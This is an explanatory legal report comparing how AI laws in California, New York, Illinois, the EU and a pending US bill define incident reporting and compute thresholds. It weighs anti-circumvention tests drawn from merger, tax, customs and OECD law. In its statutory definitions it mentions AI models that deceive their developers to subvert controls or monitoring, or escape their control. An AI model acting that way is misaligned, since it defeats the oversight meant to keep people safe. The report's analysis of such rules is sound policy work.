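# Rules against circumventing AI incident reports and compute declarations: how they are drafted and enforced

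## What must AI developers report, and what does a rule against circumvention add?

Developers of the most powerful AI models file incident reports to notify public authorities that a defined harmful or dangerous event involving a model has occurred. They file compute declarations to notify authorities that a model's training has used, or will use, more than a set amount of computation. The European Union requires both. California requires incident reports, and New York and Illinois will start requiring them in January 2027. A federal bill is pending in the US Congress.

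A rule against circumvention forbids a developer to arrange facts or appearances so that one of these duties seems not to apply even though the case is one it was meant to cover. Legislators have long attached such rules to duties that apply above or below a numerical threshold. For example, American banks must report large cash transactions, and a customer who splits up a deposit to stay under the reporting threshold commits an offence even if the money was obtained legally.

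### An event and a number

An event starts the duty to file an incident report, together with what the developer knows about that event. The three state laws define the event in nearly identical words. In California's SB 53, whose definitions the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
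- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. So if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft alone does not oblige the developer to report in any of the three states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the pending federal bill, would require a report, because it drops the injury condition for both weight theft and loss of control. A company in California that doesn't disclose a theft in which nobody was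 hurt is therefore not circumventing the reporting rule, since it owed no report.

The statutes differ more on what a developer must know before the reporting deadline starts to run. California developers have 15 days from "discovering" the incident, according to the reporting section that Counsel Stack reproduces. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses only the reasonable-belief trigger. That wording probably matters more than the difference between three days and fifteen. A team that has the logs but has not yet classified the event as an incident may not have "discovered" one, but it may well have facts that would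 support a reasonable belief. Neither wording clearly covers a developer that never gathers the facts.

A compute declaration needs no event at all. A number starts the duty, and the number is an amount of training compute.

Training compute is the total number of simple arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in operations per second, is a separate quantity. The American threshold is 10^26 operations. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. The European threshold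 is 10^25, a tenth of the American one.

Legislators like the 10^26 threshold because a developer can estimate compute before training, an outsider can verify it afterwards, and runs of this size are too expensive for universities and small firms. The article defends compute only as a filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely, and considers it a poor measure of how dangerous any one model is. It cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute roughly every nine months. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, is more critical, finding no strong technical basis for the figure. No model on the market had passed 10^26 when the US government first used it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by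 2030. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the compute.

A regulator depends on both compute declarations and incident reports because it cannot see inside the company. Developers train models in private data centres and may use a new model internally for some time before anyone outside the company has access to it. The state laws also let members of the public report incidents, but they will rarely know that a model subverted its developer's monitoring. Declarations identify the companies to watch before there is any incident to report. Without them, a regulator that receives no incident reports from a company cannot tell whether nothing happened, the company failed to report, or the rules never covered the company.

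### The instruments as they stand in December 2026

All three American states and the federal bill use the same threshold. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, treats the state definitions as materially identical. Reporting deadlines, recipients and legal status vary.

| Instrument | Status | Compute threshold | Incident report: deadline and recipient | Compute declaration |
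|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 | 15 days from discovery; Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; new office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits and safety frameworks from 2028 | More than 10^26 | 72 hours from reasonable belief; state emergency management agency and Attorney General | None |
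| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committees, under revision | More than 10^26 | 72 hours from reasonable belief; Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In application | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Not applicable | Two weeks; European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In application | Models with systemic risk, including those presumed so under Article 51 | Without undue delay; the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not applicable |
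| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None | Generally 15 days at most from awareness, less for the gravest cases; national market surveillance authorities | Not applicable |

All four American texts add a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These reports go to the police or, under the state laws, to another suitable authority.

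Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the law's definitions close to California's and, as Maldonado notes, removed language that had covered distilled models, meaning smaller models trained to reproduce a larger one's behaviour.

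The federal bill is the least settled of the five. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text was still unpublished on 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, and the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

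In Europe, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the obligations for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on use (hiring, for instance), not on training compute. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, and reports that nothing already in force was rolled back. Article 73 reports concern these systems, so they will probably matter little before December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the compute notification, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the text as at 27 July 2026, still has a two-week deadline.

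### Who has to declare compute

Of these instruments, only the EU AI Act contains a true compute declaration. Article 52, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the threshold is met. The Act's drafters justified requiring notice in advance in a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page. They reasoned that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute up front. A provider therefore usually knows how much compute a training run will use before the run ends.

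The European threshold also works as a presumption, and a provider above 10^25 may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission learns of an unreported model that does pose such risk, it may designate the model itself. A provider therefore cannot count on staying outside the regime by not reporting its compute.

American legislators instead use compute to decide which companies must report. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations on a model is a "frontier developer" and must report incidents. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates (companies under common control with it), it is a "large frontier developer" with further duties. In New York and Illinois those duties include filing a disclosure statement, and the federal bill has a similar requirement, with different financial tests for who counts as large.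 The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but none of the three texts lists a compute figure among its contents. A company that files one concedes that it has crossed 10^26 with some model, but the authority does not learn which model or by how much. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for the figure later.

California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. An American company that keeps its compute count under 10^26 therefore avoids both some paperwork about compute and the duty to report incidents.

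The United States once came close to requiring a real compute declaration. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies as the first compute threshold in operation anywhere. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training, security and testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for quarterly reporting. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. The same duty would have covered very large computing clusters. The bureau had not made the rule final when President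 Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The three states and the federal bill adopted the 10^26 threshold without the quarterly report.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold for cumulative training compute, which is set by decree. Operators of models above the threshold must assess and manage risks and submit the results to the science ministry. The submission concerns safety measures more than the compute figure, so the Korean law is closer to the American pattern than to the European one.

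### Three wrongs

A developer can leave an authority uninformed in three ways, and ordinary reporting law already deals with two of them.

Suppose a developer in New York learns on a Monday that it lost control of a frontier model and that a technician was injured as a result. If the developer has sent no report by Friday, a statute needs only a duty to report and a deadline to make that failure a violation.

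If the developer instead files on Tuesday but knowingly blames the injury on a faulty cable, that is false reporting. New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except those made reasonably and in good faith. They separately penalise false information in a disclosure statement. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers only the public reports that accompany a new model. But general federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency about a material matter, so a false incident report could still be prosecuted.

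In the third case, a company in California plans a training project of 1.6 × 10^26 operations and gives half the work to a sister company solely to stay below the threshold. Each company then counts only its own 8 × 10^25 operations. Neither has lied, and on their reading neither has missed a deadline, because neither is a frontier developer and so no deadline began to run. If the finished model later causes an incident, they will argue that they don't have to report that either.

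The state could argue that the statute adds the two halves together. It might win, since the definition of a frontier model counts later modifications as well as the original run. The third wrong would then be the same as the first, a failure to report. But the California definitions expressly add affiliates together for revenue and do not do so for compute, and a defence lawyer would stress that difference.

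With a rule against circumvention, the authority doesn't have to make that argument. The rule can make the split a violation, or it can direct the authority to ignore the split and apply the reporting duty as if one company had done all the work. Either version can also catch companies that divided a training project for reasons unrelated to reporting, because the two kinds of division can look the same from the outside.

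## Where does lawful avoidance end and circumvention begin?

Suppose a company in California drops its plan for a model of 1.6 × 10^26 operations and trains one with 8 × 10^25 to avoid owing the state incident reports. A second company with the same plan and motive splits the work with a sister company instead.

Most people would say that the first company avoided the duty lawfully and the second circumvented it, though both had the same motive and would put the same figure on a form. A law against doing anything to avoid a report covers both companies, while a law that only compares each company's own figure with the threshold covers neither.

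The difference is that the first company gave something up. Its model used half the compute and is probably weaker as a result.

### What a real cut in compute costs

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list the effect of cutting compute among the advantages of regulating by it. For a given model architecture and training algorithm, they argue, capability rises with compute, so a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a less capable model, which usually poses less risk. Other measures are easier to game, since a developer might change its score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much. If Heim and Koessler are right, staying under the threshold by cutting compute does little to undermine the law, because it also reduces the danger that worried legislators.

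The argument is sound as long as the architecture and the algorithm stay the same. Better algorithms deliver the same capability with less compute, and Heim and Koessler class such improvements as natural progress, not circumvention. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but a company with an unpublished improvement can use it either to build a stronger model or to build an equally capable model below the threshold.

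Work done after the main training run also weakens the argument. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. Even at the low end, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could then perform like an unenhanced one trained with 4 × 10^26. The same enhancements would have improved the larger model too, so the smaller one would still be weaker, but it may be more capable than legislators expected any model below 10^26 to be. Distilling someone else's large model has a similar effect.

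None of this applies to the second company, because dividing the work on paper doesn't reduce the number of operations. A drafter needs a test that allows real cuts but catches those that exist only on paper. Older laws contain four possible tests, based on the company's purpose, the substance behind a legal device, whether an arrangement has any genuine substance at all, or the effect alone.

### Purpose: the Digital Markets Act

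The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", platform companies that pass thresholds of size and use. One threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company could try to stay below it by presenting one service as two. Article 13(1) therefore forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services "in order to circumvent" the thresholds by contractual, commercial, technical or other means.

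The article applies only if a company divides a service and does so to stay small. It doesn't cover a company that closes a service for the same reason. Applied to compute, the same wording would not cover a company that trains a smaller model, but it would cover one that divides a project, provided that the authority could prove why the company divided it.

That proof is hard to get because companies rarely write such a reason down, and a large group can nearly always offer another one, such as that the sister company had idle chips, a separate team or a better tax position. Sometimes the other reason is also true, and the words "in order to" don't settle what happens when a company had two reasons.

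Article 13 seems designed for this case. The Commission may still designate the company as a gatekeeper after such a division, and it needs only a suspicion to demand any information it considers necessary to investigate. It can therefore bring the company under the Act without proving the company's motive.

Regulators can settle some disputes over how to count a company's services without considering its motive. Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action* has a section on companies' claims that one platform service was really several. Apple, for instance, argued in 2023 that its Safari browser was three browsers, one each for phones, tablets and computers. The Commission counted them as one without having to accuse Apple of circumvention. A law that defines its unit of counting well will need its anti-circumvention clause less often.

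For companies that are already gatekeepers, Article 13(4) bans any behaviour that undermines effective compliance with their main duties, whatever its purpose. This different test makes sense because a designated company knows that the duties apply to it.

### Disregard of the device: the US merger rule

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities of an acquisition worth more than $50 million, a threshold adjusted annually, and wait before completing it. Rule 801.90, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1978 under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, covers attempts to avoid the filing. The authorities disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation" and apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

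One of the rule's own examples resembles the divided training project. A company wants to sell twenty hardware stores, together worth more than $50 million. The buyer and seller sign five $12 million contracts, each for four stores, and complete them on successive days. No single contract reaches the threshold, but because the purpose of using five contracts appears to be avoidance, the authorities treat them as one $60 million sale and the parties have to file.

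The best-known real case concerns Toshiba, which needed money before its financial year ended in March 2016 and agreed to sell its medical subsidiary to Canon. A normal filing would have taken too long. According to an FTC article on the case, the companies set up a third company, which bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900. Canon paid roughly $6 billion for one non-voting share and options, and took control later. The FTC accepted that Toshiba's hurry was real and unrelated to harming competition, but did not consider this a defence, because the benefit Toshiba wanted, early payment, came directly from delaying the filing. Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each.

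The article breaks the rule into two questions. The first is whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. If it does, the second is whether the law would require a filing for the real underlying transaction. A structure violates the rule only if the answer to both is yes. Someone who buys shares worth less than the threshold purely to escape review does not violate the rule, because the purchase really is that small. An FTC staff member, replying to one inquirer, accepted a structure on this ground even though the parties had chosen it to avoid a filing.

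These two questions distinguish the two California companies better than a simple ban on avoidance would. The first company wanted to avoid reporting, but its model is not part of a larger project. The second company's two halves make up a single project of 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

The merger rule also deals with plans that change. In a letter to the FTC, a lawyer argued that a joint venture did not become reportable because its partners later agreed to put in more money. The lawyer also noted that the staff had warned that it would be an avoidance device if the partners had really agreed on the larger sum at the outset and presented it as non-binding. By this reasoning, a developer that stops below 10^26 and continues a year later would not be circumventing the rule if it decided to continue only then, but would be if it had planned the whole run from the start.

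A rule that applies to a transaction's substance rather than its form works only if the law covers that substance. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired its founder and core engineers. *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains why the companies made no merger filing. The FTC's staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the merger rules, whatever its price, and hiring people is not an acquisition. Groq also kept operating and can license its technology to others. The firm concludes that such deals do not by themselves violate Rule 801.90, but it makes an exception for licences that are non-exclusive only in name, as when the seller dissolves after granting one.

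The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid review, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* adds that Nvidia received a formal request for information. In January, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that no "one-size-fits-all rule" could determine when such deals need a filing, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*.

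HSF Kramer also doubts that asking what benefit lies behind a structure, as the FTC does, can settle every case, and it lists warning signs from past enforcement. Several could apply to a training project: one company acts as another's agent and has no stake of its own, ownership shifts once the filing is out of the way, or a series of steps amounts to a reportable transaction when treated as one. A sister company that trained half a model at the parent's expense and then handed everything over would show all three signs. Courts have barely tested these signs, though, because every enforcement action that HSF Kramer describes, from the 1980s to 2019, ended in a settlement.

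### Genuine substance: the tax rules

Tax lawyers have worked on the same problem for longer. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares, and she wanted to sell them without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a new company, had the shares moved into it, dissolved it six days after creating it and received the shares in what the tax code called a reorganisation. Every step complied with the wording of the code.

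In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. It then asked whether what Mrs Gregory had done, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". The court found that it was not, because the company she had set up had no business and existed only to pass shares on to her. HSF Kramer invokes Judge Learned Hand's remark that people may arrange their affairs to keep taxes low, which Hand made when he ruled against Mrs Gregory in the lower court.

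Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it apart from those effects. If a transaction fails this test, the penalty is 20% of the resulting unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

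Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive (2016) tells member states to ignore corporate tax arrangements that are "not genuine" if one of their main purposes was a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The repetition is deliberate, and it means the rule does not apply to a scheme if reasonable people could disagree about it. The tax authority must also consult an independent panel before it uses the rule. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion.

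An authority applying a substance test to a divided training project would compare it with the same project undivided, ignoring any effect on reporting. If the same people would train the same model on the same chips either way, and the same company would end up with it, the division has no substance. Training a smaller model easily passes the test, because the developer ends up with less to sell.

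But a company can buy substance. If the sister company hires engineers, pays for its own chips and sells a product based on its half of the work, the division changes something real, even if its founders set it up to escape the law. Tax courts can ask who stood to gain or lose money. There is less to measure in a training project, though an authority could look at who paid, who bore the risk of failure and who received the finished weights.

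### Effect: the US customs definition

The tests so far all give some weight to what the company was trying to do, but American customs law has one that does not require intent. Section 1517 of the customs title of the U.S. Code, *Procedures for investigating claims of evasion of antidumping and countervailing duty orders*, concerns extra duties on goods that are unfairly cheap or subsidised. An importer evades these duties if it brings in covered goods by means of a material false statement, false act or omission that results in lower duties or none. The section excuses clerical errors, but the customs commissioner may withdraw the excuse if the errors form part of a pattern of negligence. If an importer does not cooperate, the commissioner may draw conclusions against it.

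Typical cases are simple. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Evasion of AD Duties on Hangers from China* describes four importers that declared Chinese wire hangers as Thai. The firm's *Evasion of AD/CV Duties on Quartz Surface Products* describes an importer that classified Chinese quartz products as crushed glass until laboratory samples showed otherwise. Customs did not have to prove what any of these companies knew or intended. Importers owe the duty regardless of fault, but a separate section of the same title, *Penalties for fraud, gross negligence, and negligence*, requires at least negligence before they can be penalized.

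Such a test would be easy for a regulator to enforce. Under it, a developer that misread the counting rules and declared too little compute would have evaded its duty, even if the mistake was honest. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences for the developer. It seems fair to make it file a correct declaration, but harsh to fine it as if it had cheated.

The customs test also has a gap where it matters most for a law on compute, because its definition requires something false or an omission. The second California company may have told no lies, and California has no compute declaration from which it could have omitted anything. The test also applies only to "covered" goods, and customs officials who cannot tell whether goods are covered must refer the question to the Commerce Department. Whether two halves of a training project count as one project is the same kind of question.

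Removing the falsity requirement would not help, because a law covering every act that prevents a report would also cover the smaller model. A test based on effect needs a second condition to distinguish harmful from harmless non-reporting.

### A test built for a reporting duty

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written such a condition into its Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The standard obliges banks to report the accounts of foreign residents to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the account holder's home country. As in merger control, the duty is to report, and the tax itself is a separate matter. Participating countries must have rules against practices "intended to circumvent" the reporting. Britain did this with a disregard rule. If avoiding an obligation was a main purpose of an arrangement, the British regulations apply as if the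 arrangement did not exist.

Banks and advisers kept selling ways around the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), and the OECD responded with its *Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2018). The rules define an avoidance arrangement as one for which "it is reasonable to conclude" that it is designed to circumvent the reporting laws, is marketed that way, or has that effect. They list seven typical features, such as using a product that works like a bank account but falls outside the definition of one. But an arrangement that leads to non-reporting does not have the effect of circumventing the law if the non-reporting doesn't undermine the law's "policy intent".

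The OECD's commentary shows how to apply that condition:

- Someone who withdraws money from a reportable account to buy an apartment has not circumvented anything, because governments left real estate out of the standard on purpose.
- Moving the money into an exempt pension product is normally fine too. Marketing a scheme that uses the exemption against its rationale is not.
- Moving an account to the United States is harmless if the American authorities send the same information to the holder's home country.
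- Dividing an account to keep each part under the $250,000 reporting threshold is an avoidance arrangement.
- So is naming a charity as a trust's only beneficiary when the account opens and replacing it with the real beneficiaries afterwards.

The apartment corresponds to the smaller model, and the divided account to the divided project. The OECD also judges motive by what a reasonable professional adviser who fully understood the arrangement would conclude, regardless of what the people involved intended.

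A definition this wide would be alarming in a criminal statute, but here it only triggers another report. Anyone who designs or markets the arrangement, or knowingly helps with it, has 30 days to describe it to the tax authority, even though the arrangement may be legal. A submission in the magazine Tax Adviser objected that the words "has the effect of" widened the scope, while the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, found the rules too weak and too dependent on the good faith of the people who sell the schemes.

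The OECD answered a similar doubt in its question-and-answer paper, *Mandatory Disclosure Rules for Addressing CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2023). Investigations after the Panama Papers leak showed that these schemes usually involve several regulated firms, which are likely to obey a disclosure rule even against their client's wishes. Many rich clients also prefer structures that formally comply with every requirement. The same could be true of AI developers, which rely on law firms, auditors and cloud providers. Britain has adopted the OECD's model rules, as HMRC's *Introduction to Mandatory Disclosure Rules (MDR)* sets out.

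The OECD's condition works only if people can tell what the policy was, which is less clear for compute thresholds than for bank accounts. A small distilled model is like the apartment if legislators wanted to see very large training runs, but more like the imitation bank account if they wanted to see very capable models and used compute as a proxy. New York's legislators deleted the language on distilled models from their law, which suggests that they left such models out on purpose, and the OECD commentary says it is not meant to second-guess such choices. In the EU, where the threshold is only a presumption, the law is still meant to address capable models below 10^25.

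### Precise rules and broad standards

Each of these tests leaves some companies uncertain, and legal scholars have long argued about how much uncertainty is tolerable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is settled. A rule, such as "more than 10^26 operations", settles it before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "arrangements that undermine the purpose of this Act", leaves a court to settle it afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply because every company has to predict what a court will decide. A rule is therefore worth the extra drafting when the same conduct occurs often, and a standard suits rare and varied cases.

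Kaplow reasons that the more often a law applies, the stronger the case for a rule over a standard. Banks need a rule for cash deposits because they handle millions of them. Training runs above 10^26 operations are still rare, so by the same reasoning a standard suits compute better than it suits cash.

Precise rules also encourage people to plan around them. In 1988 FTC staff approved a joint venture that avoided notification because it was a partnership, and said they knew of the "partnership formation loophole" and that it might be changed. The rule that now covers new partnerships dates from 2005. According to HSF Kramer, two partners with 49% each and an unrelated third with 2% can still avoid a filing on some deals, as long as they have no plan to buy out the 2%.

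David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that any simple rule treats some unusual transactions wrongly. This would do little harm if those transactions stayed rare, but people seek them out and make them common. Legislators who rely on rules alone must then patch each gap, and the law ends up more complicated than if they had backed a few simple rules with one broad anti-abuse standard.

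The argument against standards is that they create uncertainty. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that if companies can't tell whether a law covers them, some will comply too much and others too little. But it also warns against relying on a compute threshold alone, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it.

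In May 2024, California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The second test was a standard that would have reached efficient models below the numerical threshold. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators amended it repeatedly and replaced the standard with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only narrow the bill's coverage. The governor vetoed the bill despite these changes.

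In *Good Faith and Law Evasion* (2011), Samuel Buell looks to the accused's state of mind for a solution. Under a vague law, someone who sincerely believed an arrangement was proper has a claim to leniency, unlike someone who knew better and hid it. This protects honest companies, but it brings back the problem of proving what people thought, which divided the US Supreme Court in *Ratzlaf* (1994), where a gambler had split up his payments to avoid cash reports.

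Weisbach's combination of a numerical threshold and a standard fits compute best. The threshold would decide who normally has to file, and the standard would cover devices for avoiding it. Companies would be less uncertain about the standard if they could ask the regulator how it applies before they act. The FTC's staff have answered such questions for decades, sometimes by telephone. Few companies train models near 10^26 operations, so they would not overwhelm an office that did the same.

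### How the tests sort typical conduct

The table applies the wording of these laws to training runs by analogy, since they were written for other purposes. "Lawful" means only that the conduct would not count as circumvention under the test. The developer that miscounts, for example, must still submit a correct declaration. The customs column is marked "doubtful" for every divided project because the answer depends on whether the developer omitted something it had to declare. In the OECD column, "circumventing" means that the arrangement must be disclosed, but there is no penalty for the arrangement itself.

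| Conduct | Purpose (Digital Markets Act) | Disregard (merger rule) | Substance (tax rules) | Effect (customs law) | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model in order to avoid filing | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Distilling a small, capable model from another company's large one | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Doubtful |
| Dividing one project between sister companies only to avoid filing | Circumventing | Circumventing | Circumventing | Doubtful | Circumventing |
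| Dividing it partly to avoid filing and partly for commercial reasons | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Circumventing |
| Dividing it for commercial reasons alone | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Doubtful | Circumventing, if the missing report defeats the law's purpose |
| Declaring too little compute after an honest misreading of the counting rules | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Circumventing | Lawful |

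## What do AI laws and bills now say about evasion?

No American AI law contains any of these tests. The three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, use the words "evade" and "circumvent" to describe AI models. They count a model "evading the control" of its developer as one kind of catastrophic risk, and they require a large developer's safety framework to deal with the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. None of them forbids a developer to evade or circumvent a report, and the FRONTIER Act has no such clause for reports either.

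AI laws and bills address evasion mainly through broad definitions and bans on false statements. A few clauses target avoidance directly, but most protect something other than a report.

### Who counts as one developer

The New York State Legislature's amended RAISE Act places its duties on a "person", which it defines to include any "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly used the same phrase. If two sister companies in New York divided a training project, the state could argue that they acted in concert and therefore crossed the threshold as one person.

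This argument doesn't depend on motive, so it would also cover companies that divided the work for ordinary commercial reasons. The state would have to prove only that the companies coordinated, which their contracts and shared staff would probably show.

The argument could still fail, because a court might limit the phrase to groups that resemble the organisations listed before it, such as partnerships, syndicates and joint ventures. The revenue test also weakens the argument, because it expressly adds affiliates, which would hardly be necessary if "person" already covered a whole corporate family. No court has decided the point, since neither law is in force until January. A court that treats the companies as one person must also find that they trained one model.

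California's law is weaker. SB 53's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, include "affiliate" but don't define "person". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, did define it, with the same "acting in concert" wording that New York and Illinois now use. A company that divides a training project therefore has a better defence in California than in the other two states, though lawyers often treat the three laws as interchangeable.

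New York and Illinois also require disclosures that can reveal some corporate reorganisations. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owned 5% or more of it, or of its predecessors, in the previous five years. But only companies that accept that they are large frontier developers file the statement, so it won't reveal a company that reorganised to stay outside the law.

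### Three versions of the ban on false statements

New York's rule on false statements has changed a good deal since Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first RAISE bill in March 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) said a large developer must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents it had to produce, including incident reports.

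They also included an annual statement of the cost of the computing used to train the company's frontier models. This was close to a compute declaration, though in dollars, and the bill capped the fine for most violations at a percentage of the reported figure. A company could have lowered its own maximum fine by understating its compute cost, which made the ban on false statements important there. The amended Act does not include the compute statement. The ban on knowing falsehoods and omissions lasted longer, and the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, written before the governor signed the law, describes it as covering safety protocols and incident disclosures.

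The amended Act instead uses the wording of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois has the same rule and exception. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among several amendments that narrowed SB 53.

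Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey "a false impression". The ban applies only to the transparency report that a developer publishes when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and only to subjects that the report must cover. The bill also has the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

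| | First RAISE bill | Amended RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule applies | Documents required by the bill's transparency section, including incident reports | Any statement | Transparency reports only |
| Subject of the statement | Anything in or regarding those documents | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also compliance with their frameworks | Subjects the report must cover |
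| Omissions | Covered | Only if they make a statement misleading | Only if they convey a false impression |
| Proof that the developer knew | Required | Not required | Required |
| Proof that the error was material | Required for misleading statements | Required | Not required |
| Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | No | Yes | Yes |

Dropping "knowingly" makes New York's rule easier to enforce. Under the first version, the attorney general would have had to prove that the company knew its statement was false, which is hard when the engineers who know the facts don't write the reports. Under the amended Act, the state has to prove only that the statement was materially false or misleading and concerned one of the listed subjects. The developer can then invoke the exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Act doesn't say who has to prove this,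 but courts usually put the burden on the party relying on an exception.

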